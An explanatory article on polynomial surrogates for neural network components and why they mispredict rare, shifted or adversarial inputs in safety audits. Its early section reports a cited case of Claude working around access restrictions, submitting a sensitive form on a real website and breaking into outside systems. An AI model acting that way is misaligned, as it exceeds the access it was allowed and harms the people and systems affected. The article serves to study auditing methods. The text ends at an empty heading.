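# Can low-order polynomial surrogates predict how a neural network behaves on rare inputs?

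## What a polynomial surrogate is and what an audit asks of it

A polynomial surrogate is a polynomial that an analyst studies in place of a neural network or one of its components. A polynomial is a sum of terms, each a product of input values multiplied by a constant, called its coefficient. The degree, or order, is the highest number of input values multiplied together in any term, so 2 + 3x₁ − x₁x₂ has degree two. "Low-order" here means degree one, two or three. Low-order polynomials are convenient because their averages, variances and slopes can be calculated from the coefficients with ordinary algebra, which is rarely possible for a trained network.

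Since the mid-twentieth century, engineers have used this method to model unknown nonlinear systems such as radio receivers, amplifiers and animal neurons. They usually choose the coefficients to keep the average error small over some distribution of inputs, called the fitting distribution. Someone who audits a network for safety often cares about inputs that this distribution seldom or never produces. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its language model Claude worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In a separate search of roughly 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found only four incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems, none of which the company's pre-release testing had anticipated.

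The component that researchers most often replace is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An MLP multiplies a vector of inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting value, and multiplies by a second matrix. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, typically contain one MLP in every layer. The nonlinear function in the middle is the activation function, and two are common:

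ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

GELU(x) = x Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean zero, variance one) falls below x. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and GELU is a smoothed version of it. All the other steps in an MLP are linear, so replacing each activation function with a quadratic turns the whole block into a polynomial of degree two. Chaining two of these blocks gives degree four and chaining three gives degree eight, which is one reason to replace components one at a time.

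### The Volterra series

The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra developed the theory behind these models in 1887, and Norbert Wiener brought it into engineering with a wartime report of 1942 on radar noise in a nonlinear receiver. The Volterra series is a power series for systems with memory, meaning systems whose present output depends on past inputs as well as the present one. To second order, for a signal measured at discrete time steps, it reads:

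y(t) = h₀ + Σᵢ h₁(i) u(t−i) + Σᵢ Σⱼ h₂(i,j) u(t−i) u(t−j)

The input at time t is u(t), the output is y(t), and i and j count steps into the past, starting from zero. A kernel is the set of weights for one order. The first-order kernel h₁ gives the separate effect of each past input, as in a linear filter. The second-order kernel h₂ gives the effect of pairs of inputs. A detector that responds only when two pulses arrive in successive steps would have h₁ equal to zero and a positive weight at h₂(0,1). Since the products u(t−i)u(t−j) and u(t−j)u(t−i) are equal, only the sum of their two weights affects the output. *Volterra Kernel Identification using Regularized Orthonormal Basis Functions* (2018) follows the usual convention of making the kernels symmetric, so that each system has one set of weights.

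As Usevich, Dreesen and Ishteva (2021), in *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems*, point out, the series resembles a Taylor expansion in several variables, and when the output depends on only the last L inputs it is simply a power series in L numbers. An MLP in a transformer has no memory of its own. It maps the vector in front of it, x₁ to x_d, to an output, and the series for one output value becomes:

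y = h₀ + Σᵢ h₁(i) xᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ h₂(i,j) xᵢ xⱼ

This is an ordinary multivariate polynomial of degree two. The only change is that position in the vector replaces delay in time, so what engineers learned about Volterra models with finite memory is directly relevant to polynomial surrogates for MLPs.

The number of coefficients is a problem in both settings. *A Closed-Form Skew Penalty for Volterra Cross-Correlation Identification under Non-Gaussian Input* (Zabolotnii, 2026) gives this number for d inputs and degree s as the binomial coefficient "d + s choose s". For 768 inputs, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, this is about 296,000 coefficients per output at degree two and 76 million at degree three.

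### Hermite polynomials and the Wiener-Hermite expansion

Plain powers of x make an awkward set of building blocks, because they overlap statistically. If x is a standard Gaussian variable, x² has an average of 1, so it partly duplicates the constant term, and x³ correlates strongly with x. Adding a cubic term to a fitted quadratic therefore changes the best value of the linear coefficient too. Hermite polynomials remove the overlap. The first four are:

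He₀ = 1, He₁ = x, He₂ = x² − 1, He₃ = x³ − 3x

Subtracting 1 from x² makes its average zero, and subtracting 3x from x³ removes its correlation with x. In general, E[Heⱼ(x) Heₖ(x)] is zero when j and k differ and k! when they are equal, where E[·] is the average over a standard Gaussian. Two functions are orthogonal when their product averages to zero. With several independent Gaussian inputs, the building blocks are products of the one-variable polynomials, such as x₁x₂ or (x₁² − 1)x₂. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) also uses this construction.

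Any function f whose square has a finite average under the Gaussian has an expansion in these polynomials:

f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + (c₂/2)(x² − 1) + (c₃/6)(x³ − 3x) + …, where cₖ = E[f(x) Heₖ(x)]

Cutting the expansion off at degree n gives the best polynomial of that degree in mean squared error. To see why, take any competing polynomial and write it in the same form with coefficients b₀ to bₙ. When one squares the difference between f and the competitor and averages, orthogonality removes every cross term and leaves:

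mean squared error = Σ (bₖ − cₖ)²/k! for k up to n, plus Σ cₖ²/k! for k above n

The analyst can choose only the b's, and setting each bₖ equal to cₖ makes the first sum zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) states the result for a Gaussian of any mean and variance, with x shifted and rescaled to match. The best fit depends on the Gaussian. For ReLU with inputs centred on zero, doubling the inputs' standard deviation halves the quadratic coefficient of the best fit.

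For GELU, for example, under a standard Gaussian, c₀ is about 0.282, c₁ is exactly 0.5 and c₂ is about 0.423, which gives the quadratic 0.071 + 0.5x + 0.212x². Allowing degree three would not improve the fit, because GELU is the sum of x/2 and a function symmetric about zero, which makes the cubic coefficient zero.

A common score for such a fit is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the surrogate's mean squared error divided by the variance of the original's output. It equals one minus R². An FVU of zero means a perfect fit on average, and a surrogate that always outputs the mean has an FVU of one. The best straight line for GELU under the standard Gaussian has an FVU of about 28%, and the quadratic above has about 1.8%. Like the coefficients, the FVU is specific to one distribution of inputs and can be very different under another.

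Wiener carried out the same rearrangement for systems with memory. The input is white Gaussian noise, meaning a fresh independent Gaussian draw at every time step, with variance σ². The second-order term then becomes:

Σᵢ Σⱼ k₂(i,j) u(t−i) u(t−j) − σ² Σᵢ k₂(i,i)

The subtraction plays the same role as the −1 in x² − 1. The result is the Wiener-Hermite expansion, which *The Numerical Approximation of Nonlinear Functionals and Functional Differential Equations* (2016) presents as a complete set of orthogonal polynomials whose input is a whole signal. It contains the same polynomials as the Volterra series, sorted into uncorrelated groups. Its weights k are called the Wiener kernels.

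Orthogonality also makes the kernels simple to measure, by a method Y. W. Lee and Martin Schetzen published in 1965. The experimenter feeds the system white Gaussian noise, records the output, and multiplies the output at each moment by the noise value i steps earlier. Averaging these products over a long recording cancels every contribution except that of k₁(i), and dividing the average by σ² gives k₁(i). For the second-order kernel, the experimenter subtracts the mean output, multiplies by two past noise values, averages, and divides by 2σ⁴. The experimenter doesn't need to know how the system works inside, so the method suited living neurons as well as circuits.

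The cross-correlation method needs Gaussian noise as input, and Zabolotnii measured the error when the input isn't Gaussian. The test system was quadratic, so a quadratic surrogate could in principle match it perfectly. With inputs from an asymmetric exponential distribution, cross-correlation using Hermite polynomials gave a mean squared error of 0.516, about 32 times the error of the same procedure with polynomials orthogonal under the exponential distribution. Ordinary least squares on the same data reduced the error to 0.00009. All three estimates used quadratics from the same family, so the large error came from treating exponential inputs as Gaussian. For symmetric inputs, this extra error disappears at second order.

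### Three ways to obtain a polynomial

A Taylor expansion matches the function's value and derivatives at a single point. It needs no data and is very accurate close to that point, but it doesn't control the error further away. It also needs derivatives, so ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero. Anywhere else, ReLU's expansion is one of its two straight pieces.

Least squares over a distribution minimises the average squared error, so each region of input space counts in proportion to how often inputs land there. When the distribution is Gaussian, the resulting polynomial is the truncated Hermite expansion. For other distributions, an analyst can record real inputs and outputs and find the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations, because a polynomial's output is linear in its coefficients. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) fits a linear surrogate to the recorded inputs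 and outputs of each MLP in a transformer, using least squares with a small penalty on large weights. It then replaces the MLP with the surrogate and measures how well the altered model predicts held-out text. The paper mentions condition numbers of 10 million to 100 million as typical for transformer activations, which means that the recorded vectors vary enormously more along some directions than along others. The data hardly constrain the surrogate along the directions with little variation, and an unusual input may be unusual in exactly those directions.

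Uniform approximation minimises the largest error in a chosen region, regardless of how often inputs fall in each part of it. *Modeling of Nonlinear Dynamic Systems with Volterra Polynomials* (2013) justifies using finite Volterra series with a uniform approximation theorem, which extends Weierstrass's result that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. Such theorems cover only a limited set of inputs.

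The three methods each give a different quadratic for GELU. Expansion at zero gives 0.5x + 0.399x². Least squares under a standard Gaussian gives the quadratic worked out earlier, and uniform approximation on the interval from −3 to 3 gives 0.148 + 0.5x + 0.166x².

| Input x | GELU | Taylor at 0 | Least squares, standard Gaussian | Uniform on −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
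| 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2.60 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 5.09 | 3.47 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 17.36 | 10.69 | 9.13 |

The Taylor quadratic is exact at zero but already poor at 2. The uniform quadratic is the worst of the three at zero, but it is the only one guaranteed to have an error of at most 0.15 throughout the interval. At 6 all three are far off. Using a model outside the data or region it was fitted to is called extrapolation, and a quadratic extrapolates GELU badly because it keeps curving upwards where GELU has become a straight line.

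### Three kinds of off-distribution input

An off-distribution input is either very improbable under the fitting distribution or drawn from a different distribution. The term covers three situations that place different requirements on a surrogate.

Some inputs are rare but possible under the fitting distribution. For example, a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. The least-squares quadratic for GELU is off by 4.7 at 6. The fit includes this error but weights it so lightly that all inputs beyond ±6 together contribute less than a hundred-thousandth of the total mean squared error, so an FVU of 1.8% is compatible with almost any behaviour at such inputs.

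Other inputs come from a shifted distribution. An analyst might fit a surrogate on activations from encyclopedia articles and apply it while the model is operating a computer. Each input may be ordinary for the new setting. In the GELU example, moving the mean of the inputs from 0 to 3 raises the chance of exceeding 6 from one in a billion to about one in 740. An error that was too rare to matter now occurs routinely, and it can't be detected from the FVU measured on the original distribution.

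An adversary may also choose the input. A failure's low probability then offers no protection, because the adversary can submit the one-in-a-billion input on every attempt. The relevant error is the largest one over all inputs the adversary can submit. An adversary with a copy of the surrogate can also search for inputs where the surrogate's output looks harmless but the network's is not.

### Three audit tasks

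An auditor might want the surrogate to predict the network's output on a given rare input. This is the most demanding use, because the surrogate has to be accurate at that point, and a low average error elsewhere doesn't help. For GELU at 6, the least-squares quadratic gives 10.7, while the true value is 6. This use is somewhat odd when the auditor could simply run the network. It makes more sense when the surrogate covers a whole region of inputs at once, or when the auditor wants to know what a component would do in a situation that nobody can yet produce.

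Estimating how often a bad output occurs is a different task. The auditor chooses a distribution of inputs and a threshold for the output, and wants the probability that the output exceeds it. Running the network on random inputs is impractical for very rare events, because seeing a one-in-a-billion event even a few times takes billions of runs. A surrogate could help even if it is wrong on some inputs, as long as its output exceeds the threshold about as often as the network's does, but errors in the tail can make its estimate very inaccurate. For standard Gaussian inputs, GELU exceeds 3 with probability 0.0013, and the least-squares quadratic gives 0.0032, which may be good enough for some purposes. For a threshold of 6, the quadratic overstates the probability by a factor of about 11,000. The task also requires a distribution of inputs, so it doesn't apply when an adversary picks them.

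The least demanding task for a surrogate is to propose inputs to try on the real network. The auditor searches for inputs that the surrogate predicts will produce a bad output, then runs the network on each one, so a wrong proposal wastes one run. An auditor using the quadratic to look for large GELU outputs would try large positive inputs and large negative ones. The positive inputs do give large outputs, but at −6 the quadratic gives 4.7 and GELU gives practically zero. The auditor would find this error by evaluating GELU once at that input.

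There is already some evidence that surrogates can help find inputs that make a network fail. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) reports quadratic surrogates that explain well over 95% of the variance in the outputs of MLPs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The paper also uses features of the linear and quadratic surrogates to construct adversarial examples, images altered to make a classifier fail, and these worked on the original network too. A failure found this way is real however accurate the surrogate is, because it occurs in the network itself. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, since the network may fail on inputs where the surrogate shows no problem.

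## What the approximation theorems guarantee and where they stop

If a surrogate stayed within a known distance of the network on every input the auditor cares about, a search that found no failures on the surrogate would be strong evidence that the network does not fail on those inputs. Several theorems prove that such polynomials exist, but only for a limited set of inputs that the analyst chooses in advance. None of them bounds the error outside that set.

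The idea goes back to Volterra and to the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who extended Weierstrass's theorem from functions of a number to functions of a whole signal. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, give a typical modern version. It concerns a system N that turns an input signal u into an output signal Nu. The system must be causal (future inputs don't affect the present output), time-invariant (delaying the input only delays the output) and continuous (small enough changes in the input make only small changes in the output). The inputs come from a compact set K of signals that last from time 0 to time T. Then for any tolerance ε above zero there is a finite Volterra series N̂ such that:

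|Nu(t) − N̂u(t)| < ε for every u in K and every t from 0 to T

A set is compact when every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. For vectors of d numbers, every closed and bounded set is compact, such as a box that includes its edges. An MLP with ReLU or GELU is a continuous function, so polynomials can approximate it as closely as desired on any such box. Compactness is much more restrictive for signals. Franz and Schölkopf (2006) point out in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression* that it excludes the set of all signals with energy up to one, as well as periodic signals that never stop.

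### Fading memory

Boyd and Chua removed the time limit by strengthening the continuity condition. *Fading memory and the convolution theorem* (2024) credits them with the first extension of the classical result to infinite time. Their condition, fading memory, means roughly that two inputs which agree closely in the recent past produce nearly equal outputs now, even if they differed long ago. Formally, N has fading memory on K if there is a decreasing weighting function w, with values between 0 and 1 and a limit of zero, such that for each u in K and each ε > 0 some δ > 0 satisfies the following for every v in K:

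if the supremum of |u(t) − v(t)| w(−t) over all t ≤ 0 is below δ, then |Nu(0) − Nv(0)| < ε

A simple low-pass filter has fading memory, because the influence of an input s seconds old shrinks in proportion to exp(−s/τ), where τ is the filter's time constant. Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026) prove in *State-space fading memory* that a broad class of stable nonlinear systems also has fading memory as long as the inputs are bounded. They also note that any stable linear system with a limiter on its input has it.

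Boyd and Chua's theorem covers all signals whose size and rate of change stay within fixed bounds. If a time-invariant system has fading memory on this set, then for any ε > 0 some finite Volterra series stays within ε of the system's output for every signal in the set, at all times. In discrete time, the bound on the rate of change is unnecessary, and the surrogate can be an ordinary polynomial in a finite number of recent inputs. *Differentiable reservoir computing* (2019) also proves the discrete version.

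The proof uses time-invariance to reduce the problem to approximating the output at time zero as a function of the past signal. The same formula then works at every other time. The set of past signals isn't compact under the usual measure of distance, the largest gap between two signals. For example, moving a triangular pulse further and further into the past gives a sequence with no convergent subsequence, because any two signals whose pulses don't overlap differ by the full height of the pulse. Multiplying the gaps by w shrinks the contribution of older pulses toward zero, so the sequence converges to the zero signal. Boyd and Chua prove that the whole set is compact under this weighted distance, and fading memory is continuity with respect to it.

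The remaining step uses the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, a generalisation of Weierstrass's result. Suppose that for any two members of a compact set, some function in a family of continuous functions takes different values on them. Then a polynomial in finitely many functions from the family can approximate any continuous function on the set. For this family, Boyd and Chua use linear filters, each of which computes a weighted sum of past inputs. Multiplying out a polynomial in the filter outputs gives weighted products of past inputs, which is a finite Volterra series. According to *Kernel Modelling of Fading Memory Systems* (2024), later results that use neural networks instead of polynomials also depend on compactness and Stone-Weierstrass. Changing the type of surrogate therefore doesn't remove the restriction to a chosen set.

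### What the theorem leaves open

The analyst fixes M₁, M₂ and ε before the theorem supplies a polynomial, so a larger M₁ will generally require a different polynomial. The bound applies to every input in the set, including one-in-a-billion inputs and inputs that an adversary picks, but the theorem does not limit the error outside the set.

The theorem also doesn't identify the polynomial. A least-squares fit of the same degree isn't guaranteed to meet the bound, because it minimises a different error. Boyd and Chua knew of no general procedure for finding the approximation from input and output measurements alone, and they described whether a reasonably small model would be good enough as "a harder question".

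ReLU gives an idea of the degree required. On the interval from −R to R, the quadratic with the smallest maximum error is R/16 + x/2 + x²/(2R), and its error reaches R/16. At higher degrees n, the smallest possible maximum error is about 0.14R/n, which follows from Sergei Bernstein's 1914 result for |x|. Reducing the error to 1% of R therefore requires a degree of about 14, and reducing it to 0.1% requires about 140.

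In many transformers, the inputs to an MLP are bounded by design. This is an inference from the architecture, which the Volterra literature does not discuss. Before each MLP, GPT-2 normalizes the vector's 768 numbers to have mean zero and variance one, so the vector's length is at most √768, or about 27.7. (A fixed learned rescaling follows, which one can treat as part of the MLP's weights.) Every possible prompt, including an adversary's, therefore leads to an MLP input in the same bounded set, and some polynomial is accurate on that whole set.

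A low-order polynomial that meets an error bound over the full input range can still be inaccurate on typical inputs. Consider a ReLU in a block of this kind, with a weight vector of length one and no bias term. Its input can be anywhere between about −27.7 and 27.7, although typical values are around 1. The best quadratic for the full range is off by as much as 1.7, and this maximum error occurs at zero, close to where most inputs fall. A quadratic fitted to typical inputs instead is no longer guaranteed to be accurate on extreme ones.

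### The saturator and the peak-hold device

Boyd and Chua use two simple devices to show the limits of the theory. One is a saturator, which passes its input through unchanged between −1 and 1 and outputs −1 below that range and 1 above it. It has no exact Volterra series for inputs that cross the threshold. Boyd, Chua and Desoer (1984) prove in *Analytical Foundations of Volterra Series* that a Volterra series is a Taylor series around the zero signal, and that a system's response to arbitrarily small inputs determines all its (symmetric) kernels. Small inputs pass through the saturator unchanged, so every kernel above the first order would have to be zero. The series would then be linear for inputs of any size and would give 5 for an input of 5, where the saturator gives 1.

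A finite Volterra series can still approximate the saturator on a chosen range. The argument above doesn't rule this out, because the approximation is slightly wrong for small inputs too. Boyd and Chua similarly approximate a detector of root-mean-square signal strength. Its response to a constant input a is |a|, which has a corner at zero, so the detector has no exact Volterra series. They replace its square root with a polynomial that is accurate from 0 to M₁², the largest value the square root can receive when the detector's inputs are bounded.

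The saturator argument carries over to ReLU networks, although this step is again an inference. A feedforward ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear map plus a constant in each. Inside a region all derivatives above the first are zero, so a Taylor expansion of any order returns that region's map and contains no information about the next region. For example, compare these two functions:

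f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(x) + 100 ReLU(x − 5)

The networks f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(x) + 100 ReLU(x − 5) have the same Taylor expansion at x = 1, which is x. At x = 6, f gives 6 and g gives 106. An auditor who had only the expansion could not tell whether the network contained the extra unit, which is inactive for all inputs up to 5. With GELU in place of ReLU, the expansions would differ because the extra unit, though it barely changes the value at 1, lowers the second derivative there from about 0.24 to about 0.05.

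The peak-hold device outputs the largest input it has received so far. It is continuous, because changing the input by at most δ changes the output by at most δ, but it doesn't have fading memory. Boyd and Chua feed it a single triangular pulse that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The device outputs 0 before the pulse and 1 from the peak onward. Any Volterra series outputs its constant term h₀ before the pulse and returns towards h₀ long afterwards. Since h₀ can't be close to both 0 and 1, the error is at least 1/2 at some time, whatever the order of the series. This doesn't contradict the classical theorem, which only covers a finite stretch of time.

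*Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the same device lacks fading memory but satisfies a separate condition called decaying memory, a common assumption in research on neural networks with memory. A recurrent network, which feeds its own state back in at each step, can reproduce the device with only one ReLU if its state starts below all its inputs. The new state is h + ReLU(u − h), where h is the old state and u is the new input, and this equals the larger of h and u.

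### The radius of convergence

For smooth nonlinearities a Volterra series can be exact, but often only for inputs below a certain size. Boyd, Chua and Desoer define the radius of convergence ρ by:

1/ρ = lim sup ‖hₙ‖^(1/n)

In discrete time, ‖hₙ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the order-n weights. The series converges if the input's largest absolute value U is below ρ. The error from cutting the series off after order k is then at most the sum of ‖hₙ‖Uⁿ over all n above k. Someone who knows the kernels can calculate this bound without running tests.

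The activation function tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, has this Taylor series at zero:

tanh(x) = x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 − 17x⁷/315 + …

The Taylor series of tanh(x) around 0 has a radius of convergence of π/2, or about 1.57. The function is smooth for all real x, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary number iπ/2, and a power series converges only as far as the nearest such point. At x = 1, the first four partial sums are 1, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.75, which approach the true value of 0.76. At x = 2, they are 2, −0.67, 3.6 and −3.3, while the true value is 0.96, so adding terms makes the prediction worse.

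The radius of convergence varies between activation functions that look much alike. It is infinite for exact GELU but only about 2.8 for the tanh-based formula that GPT-2 uses to approximate GELU. This limit is specific to the expansion at zero. A polynomial of high enough degree, fitted on the interval from −10 to 10, can approximate tanh there to any desired accuracy.

When a unit has many inputs, the guaranteed range for each can be very small. Suppose a tanh unit has 768 inputs with weights of 0.05 or −0.05. The absolute weights add up to 38.4, so by Boyd, Chua and Desoer's definition the series is guaranteed to converge only if every input is smaller in magnitude than 1.57/38.4, or about 0.04. This limit covers the worst case, in which all the weighted inputs have the same sign. With random signs they would mostly cancel, but an adversary could choose the signs.

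Feedback makes the radius harder to determine, because the output comes from an equation that one has to solve. Irwin Sandberg's *Expansions for Nonlinear Systems* (1982) proved for the first time that a large class of systems with any finite number of nonlinear elements has a locally convergent Volterra series. "Locally" means for inputs close enough to a chosen operating point. How close depends on the system, and leaving the safe range can change the behaviour completely. Boyd, Chua and Desoer mention systems of this form:

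dx/dt = −x + x² + u

If this system starts at x = 0 and receives a constant input c, x settles at c + c² + 2c³ + 5c⁴ + … for c up to 1/4. A second-order Volterra model gives the first two terms. At c = 0.2 it predicts 0.24, while the true value is 0.28. The second-order formula has no threshold at c = 1/4, so at c = 0.3 the model still predicts that x will settle, at 0.39. The real system has no resting point there, and x grows to infinity in about 12 time units.

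### Convergence on average and at a single input

The Wiener-Hermite expansion has a weaker requirement, that the system's output have a finite mean square when the input is Gaussian noise. Saturators and ReLUs meet it. However, the expansion converges in mean squared error over the noise, and Franz and Schölkopf stress that Wiener's theory does not require a good approximation for any single input.

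For example, the table gives ReLU's Hermite expansion under a standard Gaussian, cut off at four different degrees. The terms of odd degree above one are all zero.

| Degree | FVU | Value at x = 1 (ReLU gives 1) | Value at x = 6 (ReLU gives 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3% | 0.90 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.93 | −7.6 |
| 6 | 0.8% | 0.96 | 40.3 |
| 8 | 0.5% | 0.98 | −53.3 |

The FVU falls with each added term and the prediction at 1 improves steadily, but the prediction at 6 gets worse with every row. It eventually converges to 6, though by a rough calculation the polynomial's degree must reach several hundred before the error is reliably below 1. An analyst who adds terms until the FVU looks good may therefore be making the surrogate less accurate on rare inputs.

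According to Franz and Schölkopf, Palm and Poggio showed in *The Volterra Representation and the Wiener Expansion* (1977) that neither the class of systems with a Volterra series nor the class with a Wiener expansion contains the other. ReLU, for example, has a Wiener-Hermite expansion but no Volterra series around zero. Conversely, the power series of exp(x²) converges everywhere, but the function has no Wiener-Hermite expansion because its mean square under a standard Gaussian is infinite. Once truncated at a finite order, either kind of series can be rewritten as the other, so someone who has only the polynomial can't tell which kind of convergence supports it.

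Palm and Poggio also proved that Wiener's random input has a positive probability of coming close to any continuous signal, so a long enough experiment would in principle test the system near every such signal. But the probability can be so small that a particular signal never appears in practice. Franz and Schölkopf warn that the system's response to inputs that are very improbable under the noise "may be drastically different from the model predictions".

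This was relevant to many experiments. Palm and Pöpel (1985), in *Volterra representation and Wiener-like identification of nonlinear systems*, recall that white-noise experiments boomed in the 1970s, when researchers saw them as a general way to study nonlinear systems and get the most information from the fewest assumptions.

Repeating the fit with weaker and weaker noise can detect a corner. For an analytic function, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point, the higher-order terms become negligible as the noise shrinks. For ReLU with inputs centred on zero, the best quadratic leaves 3.3% of the output variance unexplained at every noise level, because the corner has the same shape at every scale. The test only detects corners near the centre of the noise, so it would miss the extra unit in g above if the inputs stayed near 1.

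### Failures that come from memory

Large inputs and non-analytic nonlinearities can make a Volterra series fail for any system. Hysteresis, multiple steady states, subharmonics and chaos occur only in systems with memory, and raising the order of a single Volterra series does not let it represent them. Boyd, Chua and Desoer proved that if two inputs within the radius of convergence become alike over time, the outputs of a Volterra series also become alike. All four behaviors conflict with this theorem.

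Hysteresis means that the output depends on how the input reached its present value. For example, a thermostat might switch the heating on below 18°C and off above 22°C. At 20°C, the heating is on if the room warmed from below 18°C and off if it cooled from above 22°C. If the room then stays at 20°C for a long time, a Volterra model's predictions for the two histories converge to the same number, but the heating stays on in one case and off in the other. At least one prediction is therefore wrong by at least half the difference between the on and off outputs.

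A system with several steady states can likewise settle into different ones under the same input, depending on where it started. The standard example is the Duffing oscillator, a vibrating system whose restoring force includes a cubic term. Boaghe and Billings (2003), in *Subharmonic Oscillation Modeling and MISO Volterra Series*, explain that no single Volterra series can describe its behaviour around all its steady states. A separate series can describe the behaviour near each one.

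A Volterra series cannot produce subharmonics, which are outputs that repeat more slowly than the input, for instance once every three input cycles. Shifting a periodic input by one full cycle leaves it unchanged, so the same shift must leave the predicted output unchanged, and the output therefore repeats at least once per input cycle.

Boaghe and Billings worked around this limitation for two simulated Duffing oscillators, one with a subharmonic at a third of the input frequency and the other at half. They split the input into three signals for the first oscillator and two for the second, each with the same period as the subharmonic, and fitted third-order Volterra models to these signals. The normalised mean-square errors were 0.3% and 0.02%. But they had to detect the subharmonic and count its cycles before fitting, so the method can't reveal a regime that the analyst hasn't already seen.

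In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the outputs are unrelated, which is the opposite of fading memory. Boaghe and Billings describe subharmonics as the first step on the route to chaos, so both can appear in the same device as the input gets stronger. *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits* (Boyd and Chua, 1985) describes circuits with fading memory as a very wide class, but one that excludes circuits with "truly nonlinear behavior".

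These works don't discuss transformers, so the following comparison is an inference. A feedforward block such as an MLP always gives the same output for the same input vector, so it can't produce the four failures that need memory. Those failures become possible when a network runs in a loop, as when a recurrent network feeds back its internal state or an autoregressive language model adds each token (a word or word fragment) it generates to its own input.

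| Regime | A single feedforward block | Recurrent or autoregressive use |
|---|---|---|
| Large inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Non-analytic nonlinearity | Yes, with ReLU | Yes, and choosing the top-scoring token adds jumps |
| Hysteresis | No | Possible, if an early input keeps its influence |
| Several steady states | No | Possible, such as different endlessly repeated phrases |
| Subharmonics | No | Possible in recurrent networks with periodic input |
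| Chaos | No | Possible in recurrent networks; small changes can also send generated text down a different path |

Unlike the engineers' systems, language models can take into account only a limited length of text. This helps because, for a fixed length, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens are a continuous function of a long but finite list of numbers, so the classical theorem applies on any bounded set. But the polynomial would be enormous. With 1,000 tokens of 768 numbers each, a general quadratic has about 295 billion coefficients per output. A fixed length also doesn't make old inputs less important, since a model can follow an instruction at the start of a long document.

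Choosing a token also breaks the continuity condition. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small error in a surrogate can change which one the model picks, and every later step then starts from different text. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by replacing only one MLP with a surrogate and running the rest of the network and the generation loop exactly. The surrogate then needs no memory of its own, but its errors still carry into later steps and can grow.

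## How the error grows when the inputs change

A least-squares surrogate depends on the inputs as well as on the network, as the function y = x³ shows. Suppose its inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, and an analyst wants the straight line with the smallest mean squared error. By symmetry the line passes through zero, and its slope is the average of xy divided by the average of x²:

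slope = E[x⁴]/E[x²] = 3s⁴/s² = 3s²

The cubic stays the same, but the slope of its best linear fit rises from 3 at s = 1 to 12 at s = 2 and 27 at s = 3. A line refitted at each width leaves 40% of the output variance unexplained. Keeping the slope at 3 raises the unexplained share to 74% at s = 2 and 87% at s = 3.

### The best linear approximation

Engineers use the name "best linear approximation" for the linear model with the smallest mean squared error over a given class of inputs. For a polynomial with coefficients a₁ to aₙ and inputs centred on zero, *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018) gives its slope as:

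slope = Σ aₖ μₖ₊₁/μ₂, where μₖ is the average of xᵏ

When x follows a Gaussian centred on zero, its odd powers average to zero, so even powers of x in a function don't affect the best-fit slope. That slope is 3 for both 3x and 3x + 100x², so an analyst who looked only at the slope could not tell them apart.

When the inputs are Gaussian, the slope also equals the average derivative of the function, which *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* (2020) derives from a more general theorem. The derivative of ReLU is one above zero and zero below, so the slope is the probability of a positive input. It is 0.5 when the inputs have mean zero and 0.84 when their mean is one standard deviation above zero. Fakhrizadeh Esfahani, Schoukens and Vanbeylen (2016), in *Using the Best Linear Approximation With Varying Excitation Signals*, prove that the best linear approximation of a component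 without memory is a single number even when the Gaussian input has a nonzero mean. That number depends on both the mean and the variance. For x³ and an input with mean m and variance s², it is 3(m² + s²).

The best linear fit also depends on the shape of the input distribution. For x³, its slope is 3s² when the inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation s, but 1.8s² when they are uniform with the same standard deviation, because uniform inputs never reach the extreme values that a Gaussian occasionally produces. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) fit a straight line to the arctangent function using Gaussian, uniform and sine-wave inputs with the same peak value. The Gaussian inputs cluster near zero, so their line is the most accurate there. A sine wave spends most of its time near its peaks, so its line is more accurate at the extremes and less accurate in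 the middle.

When inputs are correlated and not Gaussian, a surrogate can even put weight on an input that the system doesn't use. Let a and b be independent and uniform with variance one, let x₁ = a + b/2 and x₂ = b, and let the system compute y = x₁³. The best linear fit is 2.55x₁ + 0.45x₂, although x₂ has no effect on y once x₁ is fixed. If a and b are Gaussian, the fit is 3.75x₁, with no weight on x₂. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* shows the same effect in signals, where uniform noise passed through a short filter makes a memoryless cubic look as if it had memory. Activations in a trained network are correlated and need not be Gaussian, so an auditor who reads a surrogate's coefficients as a description of the network could wrongly conclude that the network uses a particular input.

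More data doesn't remove any of these effects. Schoukens and Ljung define structural model error as the error that remains with unlimited, perfect data because the chosen family of models doesn't contain the true system. They warn that this error also invalidates the usual confidence intervals, whose formulas assume that errors are independent of the input. For a straight line fitted to xⁿ with n odd and Gaussian inputs, the standard formula understates the variance of the estimated slope by a factor of 2n + 1, or seven for a cubic. They recommend repeating the experiment with fresh inputs to measure how much the fitted model varies.

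### A fixed quadratic for ReLU

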